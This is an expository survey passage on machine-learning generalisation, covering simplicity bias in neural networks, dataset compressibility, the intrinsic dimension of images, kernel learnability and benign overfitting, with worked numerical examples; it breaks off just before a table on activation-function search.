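Listing the 50,000 training labels of CIFAR10 would take about 166,000 bits. If the labels were random, a classifier described in 10,000 bits could lower the cross-entropy from 2.30 to about 2.16 at best. The networks that Zhang and colleagues trained could fit 50,000 random labels perfectly only because they had room to store them. Anyone with the photographs and such a network could recover the labels, so the network's description must be at least about 166,000 bits long.

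Goldblum and colleagues trace the uniform no-free-lunch theorem to the fact that nearly all labellings are incompressible. Their own theorem concerns labels the classifier has already seen, so researchers can check a real dataset against it. But compressible labels aren't always learnable in practice, because they may have a short description that no practical learner could find, as with the pseudorandom functions of cryptography.

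### Compressing real datasets

To keep $K(p)$ small, Goldblum and colleagues trained networks whose weights are all determined by a few hundred or a few thousand adjustable numbers, then rounded those numbers. They applied the method to CIFAR10, CIFAR100 (a similar collection with a hundred classes) and a range of tabular datasets. In the tabular datasets they made all classes equally common, since otherwise a constant guess would compress the labels. Even counting the network and the code, the labels of both image collections and most of the tabular datasets took far less space than a plain list of them would.

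This is close to restating that networks fit their training data, but a network that stored the labels would have achieved no compression, because the calculation includes the network's own size. The calculation uses no test examples, so it would hold even if the networks had failed on new images. As with any compressor, the result is only an upper limit on complexity. It also covers only datasets that people had already collected for machine learning.

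Goldblum and colleagues also gave tables to a convolutional network, which is designed for photographs. They turned each row into a small image with one pixel per feature. Unlike neighbouring pixels in a photograph, which are usually related, neighbouring features in a table are not necessarily related. The networks still did well on tasks such as predicting clicks and airline delays, and a risk bound based on their compressed size came close to their test error. A measure of simplicity that suits photographs therefore suits at least some very different tasks, though not necessarily equally well. Other researchers have found that deep networks do worse on tables than on images.

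One test used bzip2, an ordinary file compressor, instead of a neural network. It compressed a collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes, including the decompression program, compared with 837 megabytes after random shuffling. A collection of recorded speech compressed to 8.36 gigabytes, compared with 9.69 gigabytes after shuffling. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that the probability of uniformly random text compressing as well as the reviews is less than one in ten to the power of a billion. The comparison with shuffled data is more informative, because nobody thought that reviews were random strings. It shows that the order of the text alone lets bzip2 halve the compressed size, while the order of the speech data saves only 14%.

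These figures describe inputs rather than labels, so they are limited evidence about classifying reviews or transcribing speech. They are more directly relevant to language models, whose task is to predict the next piece of text. The labels in this task come from the text itself, and compressing the text well amounts to predicting it well.

### Sequences from language models

If text has this kind of structure, a model trained on it may learn to favour simple sequences. Goldblum and colleagues tested GPT-3, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2020, on number sequences from short arithmetic formulas. The formulas used addition, multiplication, integer division, the number 2 and the position $i$ in the sequence. For example, $(2+i)\times i$ gives a sequence that begins 0, 3, 8, 15. They measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest code for a formula that produces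 it. The probability that GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with its complexity, and the largest version, with 175 billion parameters, gave simple sequences a higher probability than much smaller versions did.

To separate the effect of training from that of the architecture, they also generated binary sequences with GPT-2, an earlier model, before and after training. They measured a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest block that reproduces it by repetition, so 0101010101 has a complexity of 2. Even untrained networks produced simple ten-digit sequences exponentially more often than complex ones. The table gives the average complexity of hundred-digit sequences.

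| Source of the sequences | Average complexity |
|---|---|
| Uniformly random | 98.36 |
| GPT-2 base, untrained | 98.00 |
| GPT-2 medium, untrained | 97.99 |
| GPT-2 large, untrained | 98.00 |
| GPT-2 base, trained | 60.81 |
| GPT-2 medium, trained | 48.41 |
| GPT-2 large, trained | 46.34 |

With 100,000 sequences from each source, the difference between the untrained networks and pure chance is statistically certain, but it is less than half a symbol in a hundred. The other 37 to 52 symbols came from training. This is indirect evidence about the world, because trained language models are known to produce repetitive text, which may be more repetitive than the text they learned from. But it suggests that much of a trained model's preference for simplicity comes from its data.

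### The intrinsic dimension of images

Researchers have also directly measured the intrinsic dimension of image data, which is the number of variables needed to describe how the images differ. An ImageNet photograph at the usual resolution consists of 150,528 numbers, three for each of 224 × 224 pixels. If we chose these numbers independently at random, the result would almost certainly look like static. Photographs of a dog differ in far fewer ways, such as the camera angle, the light and the dog's posture.

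We can estimate this dimension from the distances between images. Doubling the radius around a point doubles the number of neighbours within it if the data lie along a line, and quadruples it if they lie on a surface. In $d$ dimensions, the number grows by a factor of $2^d$. So if the twentieth-nearest neighbour is twice as far away as the fifth-nearest, the data are roughly two-dimensional at that point. In 26 dimensions, the twentieth-nearest would be only about 5% further away than the fifth.

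*The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) applied a refined version of this idea, using 3 to 20 neighbours per image. It estimated the intrinsic dimension at 7 to 13 for MNIST, 13 to 26 for CIFAR10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet.

Pope and colleagues checked the method on artificial photographs from an image generator, where the number of inputs they allowed to vary sets an upper limit on the intrinsic dimension. With ten free inputs and pictures of one breed of dog, the estimates settled around ten. With 64 free inputs, however, they were only between 20 and 32, and with 128 they rose no higher. The estimates for ImageNet could therefore be much too low. Other methods give 7, 11 and 96 for CIFAR10, although Pope and colleagues distrust these methods because they did badly on the artificial photographs. All of these numbers are tiny compared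 with the 3,072 values in a CIFAR10 image, so the dimension is certainly low, though its exact value is unknown.

Intrinsic dimension also affects how many training examples a network needs. Pope and colleagues trained networks to distinguish artificial pictures of two dog breeds, basenjis and beagles. Raising the number of free inputs from 16 to 128 increased the number of training images needed for a given test error. Enlarging the pictures from 16 to 256 pixels a side, with the free inputs fixed at 128, made almost no difference. Real datasets with a higher intrinsic dimension were mostly harder to learn, with some exceptions when training sets were small. Adding noise to CIFAR10 in thousands of independent directions raised both the dimension and the number of images needed, but this is weaker evidence because noise also hides the picture's content.

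Target functions can be very complex even in a low dimension. A cube in 26 dimensions has $2^{26}$ corners, about 67 million, and an arbitrary rule could label each corner independently. ImageNet has only 1.28 million training images, so learning from it would be hopeless if the labels changed unpredictably from corner to corner. The labels must also vary in a regular way across the space of images.

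### Correlations in photographs

Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, argue that deep networks succeed on images because of specific statistical patterns in them. Their first example comes from the 1990s, well before the success of deep learning. Daniel Ruderman and William Bialek photographed trees, rocks and a stream in a New Jersey park and measured how strongly brightness varies at each spatial frequency, from broad patches of light and dark to fine detail. The strength at frequency $k$ followed a power law:

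$$S(k)=\frac{A}{k^{\,2-\eta}},\qquad \eta\approx 0.19.$$

Each time the frequency doubles, the strength falls to about 29% of its previous value, whatever frequency we start from. If the pixels were independent, the strength would be the same at every frequency. The law also means that the photographs' statistics stay the same when we zoom in or out. It still held when Ruderman reduced every photograph to pure black and white, which discards most of the information about brightness, and $\eta$ changed only from 0.19 to 0.20.

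He explained the law with an imaginary world of flat cardboard shapes, each painted a random shade of grey and dropped at a random place, so that some cover others. Two pixels have the same brightness if they fall on the same shape and unrelated brightnesses otherwise, so the correlation between pixels a distance $x$ apart is proportional to the chance that both fall on the same shape. That chance follows a power law if the apparent sizes of the shapes do. In real scenes, apparent size depends on how large objects are and how far away they are. The law therefore follows from the fairly ordinary fact that the world contains separate objects of many sizes at many distances.

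The datasets used to train networks show a similar pattern. Levi and Oz, whose work Batterman and Woodward describe, measured how much each dataset varies along each of a set of independent directions, and ranked the directions by that amount. Apart from the largest and smallest, these amounts again follow a power law, with similar exponents for handwritten digits, clothing, and photographs of animals and vehicles.

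But this law alone cannot explain why photographs can be classified. Levi and Oz also generated artificial Gaussian data with the same correlations between pairs of pixels, and these data follow the same law although they contain no objects to classify. Batterman and Woodward accept that pairwise correlations are not enough for classification and that networks must use correlations among three or more pixels. For handwritten digits, they plotted how often two given pixels are both white and how often three given pixels are all white. The plots for different digits look more distinct with three pixels, though this is a judgement by eye and not a measured error rate. They also cite experiments in which networks learned the averages and pairwise correlations of each class before the higher-order correlations.

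All this is good evidence that images have strong regularities independent of any network. It is less clear that the target functions are simple. Batterman and Woodward themselves think a function that computes correlations among many pixels is likely to be quite complicated. Such a function could still be far shorter than a list of labels, which is all a simplicity bias requires, but they have not measured its length.

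### Explanations from physics and evolution

Sterkenburg and colleagues describe three possible sources of the structure in real tasks. The world itself may be simple, people may make data simple by how they collect and classify it, or simplicity may hold only in particular domains for reasons specific to each.

Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, argue that the functions people care about often reflect properties common in physics: locality (things affect mainly their neighbours), symmetry (the same rules apply everywhere) and interactions that involve only a few variables at a time. For example, there are $2^{784}$ possible black-and-white images of 28 × 28 pixels, and an arbitrary probability distribution over them needs a separate number for nearly every image. If the logarithm of an image's probability is a sum of terms that each involve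 at most two pixels, 307,720 numbers are enough. If only adjacent pixels interact, we need 2,296. If the terms are also the same across the whole image, we need just three: one for single pixels, one for horizontal pairs and one for vertical pairs.

Physical processes are also often hierarchical, with small parts forming larger ones. Lin and colleagues prove that this structure can favour deep networks over shallow ones. A network with a single hidden layer needs at least $2^n$ units to multiply $n$ variables, which is over a million for twenty variables, while a deeper network can multiply them in stages.

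This explanation isn't circular, because the evidence for locality and symmetry comes from physics, not machine learning. However, Batterman and Woodward object that it's unclear how the low-order functions of physics relate to recognising objects in photographs. A three-number model of an image certainly couldn't draw a cat. Physics makes simple tasks possible but doesn't determine which tasks are simple, because simple laws can also produce results with no short description. For example, a coin obeys the same laws as everything else, but a record of its tosses is incompressible because the starting conditions vary irregularly from toss to toss, and the laws don't specify them.

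Evolution may partly explain why tasks involving living things often have simple solutions. In *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* (2022), Johnston and colleagues argued that a genome works somewhat like a program for building an organism. A symmetric structure takes fewer instructions than an irregular one, because the organism can reuse them for each part. Random mutations are therefore more likely to produce symmetric structures, even before natural selection acts. Johnston and colleagues found this bias in protein complexes, RNA structures and a model of gene regulation. The reasoning is the same as for Dingle and colleagues' simplicity bound, with genomes in place of weights and organisms in place of functions.

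If the argument is right, one mechanism helps to explain both why networks favour simple functions and why many biological shapes are simple. The argument isn't circular, because it doesn't depend on the success of networks. It might help to explain why tasks involving proteins or leaves have simple solutions, but it doesn't apply to airline delays. Even when a shape is simple, its label may not be a simple function of the pixels in a photograph.

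A more sweeping answer is that simplicity is a basic feature of reality. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen has proposed a fundamental principle of reasoning, that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature, and he accepts that nothing deeper can justify it. Sterkenburg and colleagues consider a related claim, that the world as a whole is simple, and find it hard to believe in such a general form. They also point out that it explains little. The success of machine learning might be evidence that the world is simple, but if we believe the claim because of that success, we cannot use it to explain the success.

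### What people collect and classify

People strongly influence how simple a dataset is. The ten classes of CIFAR10 include cats and dogs, and Batterman and Woodward note that few images are intermediate between the two. Most examples are therefore far from the boundary between classes, which makes the boundary easier to learn. The labels also record human judgements, so the target function is one that a human brain can compute from a photograph and learned from a limited number of examples.

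Sterkenburg and colleagues say that collecting data in this way does not mean putting patterns in by hand. An image classifier, for example, receives raw colour values and must find the useful patterns itself. They suggest that collecting and organising data somehow leaves simple patterns in it, which can then be found by a learner that can choose from many functions and is biased towards simple ones.

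How much this explains varies from task to task. For flight delays, people chose which columns to record, but the label depends on what happened to the aircraft. Internet text is harder to explain this way because, as Sterkenburg and colleagues observe, developers do little more than identify it as language and collect it. One could reply that language is a human product that every generation has had to learn, so forms that were too hard to learn would have tended to disappear. That would make text simple for people, but it would not explain why it is also simple for a neural network.

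People also choose tasks they expect to be learnable. Hardly anyone assembles a dataset for predicting lottery numbers, and failed projects often leave no public dataset. Well-known benchmarks are therefore a biased sample of possible tasks, which weakens any inference from them to the world in general. This limitation applies to the measurements by Goldblum and colleagues, who acknowledge that they can't be sure their results hold for all datasets.

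Selection can't be the whole explanation, however. In the mango example, fewer than one list of labels in $10^{200}$ could have a description of 334 bits or less. If tasks were drawn uniformly at random, we could inspect one for every atom in the observable universe and still expect to find none that simple. People can select learnable tasks only because the world already contains a fair number of them, and because people can recognise a promising one before they have all the data.

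### Local explanations and anthropic speculation

The third possibility Sterkenburg and colleagues describe is to give up on a single explanation for all tasks and examine each domain separately. Their example is Batterman and Woodward's work on images, in which objects in the world produce correlations that appear in photographs and that anyone can measure. They call this approach something of a retreat, because it replaces a general principle of simplicity with a set of local findings, and some of the useful biases may turn out to favour smoothness or something else. It also has the best evidence so far, since the power law in photographs rests on decades of measurements and nobody has measured the simplicity of the world as a whole.

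A commenter under Furman's post still wanted a general explanation, and suggested that the simplicity of the real world is hard to explain without anthropic reasoning, which starts from the fact that we can only observe a world in which observers exist. An animal that could predict nothing about food or danger would not survive for long, so we should expect to find ourselves in a world with at least some regularities. The commenter had in mind a stronger proposal called UDASSA, which gives every possible observer's experience a weight that halves with each extra bit in the shortest program that produces it. Most of the weight then goes to observers in worlds with short descriptions.

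This is speculation, and the commenter offered it with little enthusiasm. The stronger version assumes a preference for short programs from the start, so it can hardly explain why simplicity should matter. The weaker version is not circular, but it explains much less. Survival requires some regularity in food, danger and the weather, but a world could have all of that and still have flight delays or handwriting that no short program could predict.

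## How the learner's bias and the task jointly fix the error

Commonly used networks favour simple functions, and many datasets have simple structure, but both findings could be true without explaining why networks generalise. If the learner's bias and the task's structure together determine the error, then changing either one while keeping the other the same should change the error predictably. Researchers have tested this on small neural networks, and for kernel regression they can calculate the change.

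### Changing the bias and the target separately

Most networks are poor subjects for such a test because their bias is hard to change. In a ReLU network, changing the size of the initial weights barely affects the frequencies of functions, so if the network generalises well, some other property could be responsible. Mingard and colleagues avoided this problem by using hyperbolic tangent networks, whose simplicity bias weakens as the standard deviation of the initial weights, $\sigma_w$, increases. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the same work, shows that the bias disappears in the limit of infinite width, depth and $\sigma_w$, where every function becomes equally likely.

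The networks had seven inputs, each 0 or 1, and ten hidden layers of forty units. For each target function, Mingard and colleagues trained a network on 64 of the 128 possible inputs until it made no training errors, then tested it on the other 64. They repeated this from 1,000 random starting points for each of two settings, $\sigma_w=1$ (a strong bias) and $\sigma_w=8$ (a weaker one). For comparison, they added an unbiased learner that picks at random among all $2^{64}$ functions that fit the training data.

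| Learner | Test error on simple targets | Test error on very complex targets | Function it usually returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong bias, $\sigma_w=1$ | Lowest of the three | Poor | Simpler than the target |
| Weaker bias, $\sigma_w=8$ | Significantly higher | Poor | More complex than the target |
| No bias | Chance, 0.5 | Chance, 0.5 | Random on all unseen inputs |

The strongly biased network's advantage shrank as the targets became more complex. Valle Pérez and colleagues had already found that a network's test error rises with the complexity of its target, but they had not varied the bias.

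Mingard and colleagues estimate that even with the weaker bias, at $\sigma_w=8$, the simplest functions come up about $10^{25}$ times as often as the average function. This bias still fails because complex functions far outnumber simple ones.

A rough calculation shows how bias and target combine. Suppose again that there are $2^K$ functions of each complexity $K$, here from 0 to 127, and that each has a frequency proportional to $2^{-aK}$. A function unrelated to the target fits $m$ training labels with probability $2^{-m}$. A target of complexity $K_t$ therefore outweighs all the unrelated functions that fit once

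$$m > aK_t+\log_2\sum_{K=0}^{127}2^{(1-a)K}.$$

The table gives this number of examples for four strengths of bias.

| Strength of bias, $a$ | 20-bit target | 50-bit target | 100-bit target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 57 | 107 |
| 0.8 | 44 | 68 | 108 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 90 | 115 |
| 0 | 128 | 128 | 128 |

With 64 training examples, the strongest bias is enough for the 20-bit and 50-bit targets, and a bias of 0.8 is enough only for the 20-bit one. None of the learners can find the 100-bit target, and, as in the experiment, the strength of the bias hardly matters there. The unbiased learner would have to see every input. The calculation leaves out functions that agree with the target almost everywhere and treats training as a random draw, so it explains the pattern but doesn't predict exact errors.

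Mingard and colleagues made a more careful prediction of the same kind. A function with error $\epsilon$ fits $m$ random examples with probability of about $(1-\epsilon)^m$. With 64 examples, this is about 0.001 for a function that is wrong on a tenth of inputs, and about $5\times10^{-20}$ for one that is wrong on half. The chance that a trained network returns a function of complexity $K$ should then be roughly proportional to

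$$P(K)\times(1-\epsilon_K)^m.$$

Here $P(K)$ is the share of random weight settings that give a function of complexity $K$, and it depends only on the network. The second factor, which Mingard and colleagues calculated from the five most accurate functions they could find at that complexity, depends only on the target and the sample size. The product of the two factors matched the main trends in what the trained networks returned, for both values of $\sigma_w$ and across several targets and sample sizes.

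The prediction gets the main trends right without using any information about the optimiser. This supports the claim that the weaker simplicity bias caused the higher error. The experiment alone does not prove that claim, because raising $\sigma_w$ could also change how the optimiser behaves.

Mingard and colleagues also varied the bias by discarding every returned function whose complexity exceeded a cutoff, this time with 100 training examples. With a cutoff below the target's complexity, the learners usually could not fit the data. The error was lowest with the cutoff at the target's complexity. Above that point, the unbiased learner's error grew linearly with the cutoff, as classical theory would suggest. Each extra bit of allowed complexity doubles the number of permitted functions, which adds about 0.7 percentage points to the bound on risk. The strongly biased network's error hardly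 changed, because it rarely returned the extra functions.

The evidence is less direct for photographs and handwritten digits. Networks trained on 1,000 MNIST images or 5,000 CIFAR10 images did worse on new images as $\sigma_w$ or the number of layers increased, and random draws from the MNIST networks became more complex. The gap between the more and less biased networks narrowed when Mingard and colleagues made the MNIST task more complex by corrupting 25% or 50% of the training labels. They could not calculate the second factor of the product for networks this large, so their argument relies on the resemblance between these results and the seven-input case.

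### Simple targets that networks miss

A target can be simple and still fall outside a network's bias. One target in the 2023 version has five inputs and outputs 1 when the last two are equal and 0 otherwise, so its output string is 1001 repeated eight times. It has low complexity, but it never appeared in $10^8$ random draws.

On the parity of all the input bits, the trained networks could do worse than chance. Changing any single bit reverses the parity, so every input's nearest neighbours have the opposite label. A learner that expects similar inputs to have the same label will therefore be wrong more often than random guessing.

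According to the no-free-lunch theorems, a learner that does better than chance on simple targets must do worse than chance on others, but the extra errors can be spread very thinly. Of the $2^{128}$ functions of seven inputs, fewer than $2^{64}$ have descriptions shorter than 64 bits. A learner that made no errors on any of those could satisfy the theorems by doing worse than chance on each of the others by about three parts in $10^{20}$, a difference too small to measure. The extra errors can also fall heavily on a particular function that someone might care about, as they do with parity.

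### Learnability in kernel regression

Kernel regression predicts the output for a new input as a weighted sum of its similarities to the training inputs. The kernel, $k(x,x')$, is the formula for the similarity of two inputs. The learner fits the weights to the training outputs. A ridge penalty, if there is one, keeps the weights small but prevents an exact fit. Kernel regression is a useful substitute for neural networks because, under certain conditions, an infinitely wide network behaves exactly like kernel regression with a kernel determined by the network's architecture.

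We can break any kernel down into patterns:

$$k(x,x')=\sum_i\lambda_i\,\phi_i(x)\,\phi_i(x').$$

The patterns $\phi_i$ are called eigenfunctions. Each has an average square of 1, and any two have an average product of 0. If the inputs are ten evenly spaced points on a circle and the kernel depends only on the distance between two points, the patterns are a constant and waves of increasing frequency. The eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the weight the kernel gives pattern $i$, and the learner needs fewer examples to learn a pattern with a larger eigenvalue.

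Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Spectral bias and task-model alignment explain generalization*, derived a formula for the expected error that applies to any kernel and any data distribution. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, found a simpler way to derive and read such formulas. They use a quantity called learnability. To find the learnability of a pattern, we make that pattern the target, train on $n$ examples, and take the average product of the target and the learned function. A learnability of 0 means that the learner has picked up nothing of the pattern, and 1 means that it has learned the pattern completely. It is approximately

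$$L_i=\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa},$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive number that is the same for all patterns and falls as $n$ grows. When there is no ridge penalty, the learnabilities satisfy

$$\sum_i L_i=n,$$

and this condition fixes $\kappa$.

Without a ridge penalty, the learnabilities of all the patterns thus add up to $n$, one unit per training example. With a ridge penalty, the total is less than $n$. Increasing one pattern's eigenvalue can only raise that pattern's learnability and lower the others. Simon and colleagues prove this conservation law exactly for samples of any size. They also trained real networks on the ten-point circle, with each of the ten patterns in turn as the target. The learnabilities added up to $n$ exactly for kernel regression and approximately for wide networks, whatever the activation function and number of layers.

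They describe the law as a stronger version of the no-free-lunch theorem. Wolpert's theorem averages over all possible targets, and there are so many of these that we can learn little from the average about any one learner in practice. The conservation law needs only one complete set of patterns.

There are 184,756 ways to choose ten positions in a twenty-bit string, and each gives a different parity function. A kernel that treats all positions alike must give all of these functions the same learnability, so after 10,000 examples none can have a learnability above 10,000/184,756, or about 0.054. Simon and colleagues prove that the squared error is at least $(1-L)^2$, where $L$ is the learnability. Here that bound is 0.89, so the kernel can do only slightly better than always predicting 0, which gives an error of 1.

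The law limits kernel regression, not every learner. A program that treats the examples as linear equations modulo 2 can identify any parity function of twenty bits from thirty random strings in more than 99.9% of cases. Kernel regression can't do this because its predictions are always a weighted sum of the training outputs. Parity has a short description whichever learner is used, but only the equation solver has a bias that suits it.

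### A worked example

Let the target be a combination of patterns, $f=\sum_i v_i\phi_i$, with no noise in the labels and no ridge penalty. Simon and colleagues' formula for the expected squared error is

$$E=\frac{n}{n-\sum_i L_i^2}\;\sum_i(1-L_i)^2v_i^2.$$

The second sum is the part of the target left unlearned after the learner has learned a share $L_i$ of each pattern. The fraction in front, which is greater than 1, accounts for the error due to random variation in the sample.

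Suppose there are ten patterns, two with $\lambda=1$ and eight with $\lambda=0.1$, and the sample has three examples. The budget condition is

$$\frac{2}{1+\kappa}+\frac{0.8}{0.1+\kappa}=3,$$

so $\kappa\approx0.407$. Each strong pattern has a learnability of about 0.71 and each weak one about 0.20. The squares of the learnabilities add up to about 1.32, which makes the fraction in front 1.79. If the target is one of the strong patterns, the expected error is $1.79\times0.29^2$, or about 0.15. If it is one of the weak patterns, the error is about 1.15. Always predicting 0 would give an error of 1, so on a weak pattern the learner would do better to ignore its data.

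With six examples, the errors fall to about 0.02 on a strong pattern and 0.64 on a weak one. Both kinds of pattern can be learned, but at different speeds.

The table compares this kernel with two others that have different eigenvalues, keeping the same three examples and ten patterns. One is flat, with all ten eigenvalues equal. The other gives $\lambda=0.1$ to the first two patterns and $\lambda=1$ to the other eight.

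| Kernel | Error if the target is one of the first two patterns | Error if it is one of the other eight | Average over all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the first two | 0.15 | 1.15 | 0.95 |
| Flat | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Favours the other eight | 1.38 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

A kernel that favours two patterns does very well on them, but one that favours eight does only slightly better on those eight than the flat kernel, because it spreads three units of learnability across them. Bias also raises the average error. In this example, favouring the first two patterns helps only if more than about 45% of the targets we meet are among them.

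These numbers are approximations. To derive the formula, Simon and colleagues replace the kernel's real patterns with independent Gaussian random variables that have the same statistics. They say this step isn't rigorous, although experiments support it. Three examples is also a very small sample for such an approximation. We can check the flat kernel's number directly if the ten patterns belong to ten equally common inputs. Any two different inputs then have a similarity of 0, so the learner repeats the three values it has seen and predicts 0 everywhere else. It misses seven tenths of the target on average, which agrees with the formula.

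The error depends on the eigenvalues and on how much of the target lies on each pattern. Simplicity appears in neither the formula nor the conservation law, so a strong pattern may be a smooth wave or a jumble. Mingard and colleagues accept that kernel theory shows how a learner's bias must align with the task, but point out that it doesn't readily explain why the two so often align.

### Fitting noise without harm

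Bias and task also jointly determine whether benign overfitting is possible, meaning that a learner fits noisy labels exactly and still does well on new cases. If the labels contain random noise with variance $\varepsilon^2$, we add $\varepsilon^2$ to the second sum in the error formula, so the fraction in front multiplies the noise as well as the unlearned part of the target. Overfitting is benign only if this fraction is close to 1.

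Suppose a kernel has ten patterns with $\lambda=1$ and ten thousand with $\lambda=0.00001$, and we have 100 examples with a noise variance of 0.25. Each strong pattern has a learnability of 0.999. The learnabilities sum to 100, the number of examples, so the weak patterns share the remaining 90, at 0.009 each. The fraction in front of the error formula is then 1.12. If the target is a strong pattern, the expected error is 0.28, compared with a best possible error of 0.25, even though the learner fits every noisy label exactly.

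The weak patterns make benign overfitting possible because they absorb the noise in the training labels, and each absorbs so little that predictions on new inputs are hardly less accurate. But this works only because the learner can barely learn a weak pattern, so with this kernel overfitting cannot also be benign when the target is weak. If the target is one of the ten thousand weak patterns, the expected error is 1.38, compared with 1.25 for always predicting 0.

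*The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022) gives further reason to treat benign overfitting as a special case. It studies linear regression with squared error and many more input variables than examples, where standard training ends at the smallest-norm solution that fits the training data exactly. This solution is generally not consistent, meaning it does not approach the best possible predictor as the sample and the number of input variables grow. Whether the optimiser's preference for small norms is harmful therefore depends on the task.

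### How much bias a task demands

Tasks also differ in how much bias they need, whatever form the bias takes. *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty* (2023) defines the inductive bias complexity of a task as the minimum inductive bias that a learner needs to generalise from a fixed amount of training data. It measures this by the information needed to pick out the hypotheses that generalise well. A task needs a lot of bias if a hypothesis drawn at random from those that fit the training data is very unlikely to generalise well.

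In the hundred-cell mango grid, suppose that all cells are equally common and that we want a risk of at most 0.10, which allows ten wrong cells. After the buyer has tasted mangoes from twenty cells, $2^{80}$ labellings fit what she has tasted. About $1.9\times10^{12}$ of them, or one in 630 billion, are wrong in ten cells or fewer. Her bias has to supply 39 bits, the equivalent of 39 yes-or-no answers, to narrow the labellings down to these. After fifty cells it has to supply 16 bits, and after eighty cells less than one. After ninety cells it has to supply none, because even a labelling that is wrong in every remaining cell has a risk of only 0.10.

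The number of bits the learner's bias must supply rises steeply with the number of attributes. If she records colour and softness twice as finely, the grid has 400 cells, and after twenty tastings her bias must supply about 200 bits. If she instead keeps ten steps per attribute and adds weight as a third, the grid has 1,000 cells and her bias must supply about 520 bits. Each new attribute multiplies the number of cells by ten, while doubling the resolution of two attributes multiplies it by only four.

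This quantity differs from capacity, which describes a class of functions without reference to a task. *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty* emphasises that it also does not specify the form of the bias, so several quite different biases could meet the same requirement. The 39 bits could come from a preference for rectangles or from advance information about particular cells. The number depends on the starting assumption, which in the mango calculation was that all labellings are equally likely.

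### Is simplicity necessary?

Furman said that good performance on real tasks requires a simplicity bias in the learner and simple solutions in the tasks. For a single task, "requires" is too strong, since a learner with a record of a million coin tosses built in can match a target that has no short description. Kernel regression gives a compact example. Let $f(x)$ be 1 if the toss for cell $x$ came up heads and −1 if it came up tails. The kernel

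$$k(x,x')=f(x)f(x')$$

is 1 if two cells have the same toss and −1 if they don't. If $f$ is the target, kernel regression with this kernel learns it perfectly from one example, because the label of any single cell, together with the kernel, fixes all the rest. The kernel's whole budget goes on one pattern, and every pattern that is orthogonal to $f$ has a learnability of zero.

Less artificial cases also show that the fit between bias and task matters more than how simple or smooth the bias looks. *Population codes enable learning from few examples by shaping inductive bias* applies kernel theory to the way groups of neurons represent a quantity such as an angle. In a smooth representation, a small change in the angle always causes a small, gradual change in the neurons' responses. The paper describes cases in which a representation that isn't smooth generalises better because its strongest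 patterns match the task. With few training examples, the strongest patterns determine the error, while smoothness depends on the weakest ones.

The target does not have to be simple either, as long as a simple function comes close to it. Suppose the good mangoes on the million-cell grid form a rectangle, except that a random 1% of the cells break the rule. An exact description of this target takes about 81,000 bits, nearly all of them for the exceptions. The rectangle alone takes fewer than 40 bits and has a risk of 0.01. Similarly, Mingard and colleagues consider functions of seven inputs that output 1 on exactly 32 of the 128 input strings. Most of these functions are irregular, but a learner that always answers 0 is right on three quarters of the inputs.

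A learner has less freedom when it must do well on many different tasks. Suppose the buyer tastes fifty particular cells of the hundred-cell grid. Every learner that fits its sample then has a risk of at most 0.10 on the same share of labellings, about one in 84,000, by the counting argument behind the no-free-lunch theorems. The learner's bias determines which labellings these are but cannot increase their number.

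The same limit applies to a prior. Since its weights add up to at most 1, no more than $2^k$ functions can have a weight of $2^{-k}$ or more. Fewer than $2^k$ functions have descriptions shorter than $k$ bits, so a prior can give each of them at least that weight, but there are too many complex functions for it to do the same for them all. With $k=30$, a prior on the hundred-cell grid can give this weight to at most about a billion labellings, which is less than one in $10^{21}$. A broadly competent learner therefore needs a prior concentrated on a small fraction of the possible functions, and the tasks it meets must come from that fraction.

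The counting argument alone doesn't require the favoured functions to be simple. A learner that favoured a billion patternless labellings, chosen by coin tosses, would do just as well if its tasks came from that list. But the learner would have to contain the list, which would take about a hundred billion bits. By the reasoning behind Dingle and colleagues' simplicity bound, if a program of $c$ bits can compute a learner's prior, then any function with a weight of $2^{-k}$ has a description of about $k+c$ bits. When $c$ is small, every strongly favoured function is therefore simple. The kernel built from a million coin tosses can strongly favour a complex function only because its own description is a million bits long.

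A version of Furman's claim still holds for learners that have short descriptions, at least when "simple" is defined by one fixed description language. An untrained network is such a learner, since a short program can specify its architecture, its optimiser and the rule for drawing its initial weights. If such a learner does well from few examples on a wide range of tasks, it must favour simple functions, and the tasks must have solutions close to the ones it favours. The claim constrains a network much less if it starts from weights learned on other data, because those weights are part of its description and can hold billions of bits about which functions to expect.

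## When the simplest fitting solution is the wrong one

A learner's bias can favour the wrong function, as when kernel regression gives most of its learnability to patterns that the target lacks. For a neural network with a simplicity bias, this happens when the best solution is more complex than the functions the network tends to learn, or when a simpler, unintended rule also fits the training data. A pretrained language model has a further bias that depends on the text it was trained on.

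### Tasks that need a less simple function

In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), Teney, Jiang and colleagues looked for tasks where a weaker preference for simple functions would work better. Teney's earlier work had shown that the activation function strongly affects this preference, so they had a computer design a new activation function for each dataset.

They described each function's graph by the heights of about fifty points, joined by straight lines. In each round of the search, they gave a network new random weights and trained it on part of the training data without changing the graph. They then measured its error on the rest and moved the points to reduce that error. After the search, they fixed the graph and trained new networks with it in the ordinary way.

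The search gained very little on the image classification datasets, which were handwritten digits, clothing, house numbers and CIFAR10. When it began from a ReLU, it ended at a smooth version of one, almost identical to GeLU, a function many networks already use. Teney and colleagues suggest that researchers found ReLUs by trial and error, largely on image tasks, which would explain why they suit these tasks so well. The result may not hold for all image tasks, and *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) distinguishes the role of the bias in different types.

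The gains were larger when the network had to treat the same pictures as a regression task. It gave a single number as its answer, and the answer counted as correct if the nearest class number was the right one. In the clothing collection, T-shirts are class 0 and shirts are class 6, so the output must jump by six between garments that look much alike. The table gives accuracies in per cent for networks with four hidden layers, from the appendix to *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*

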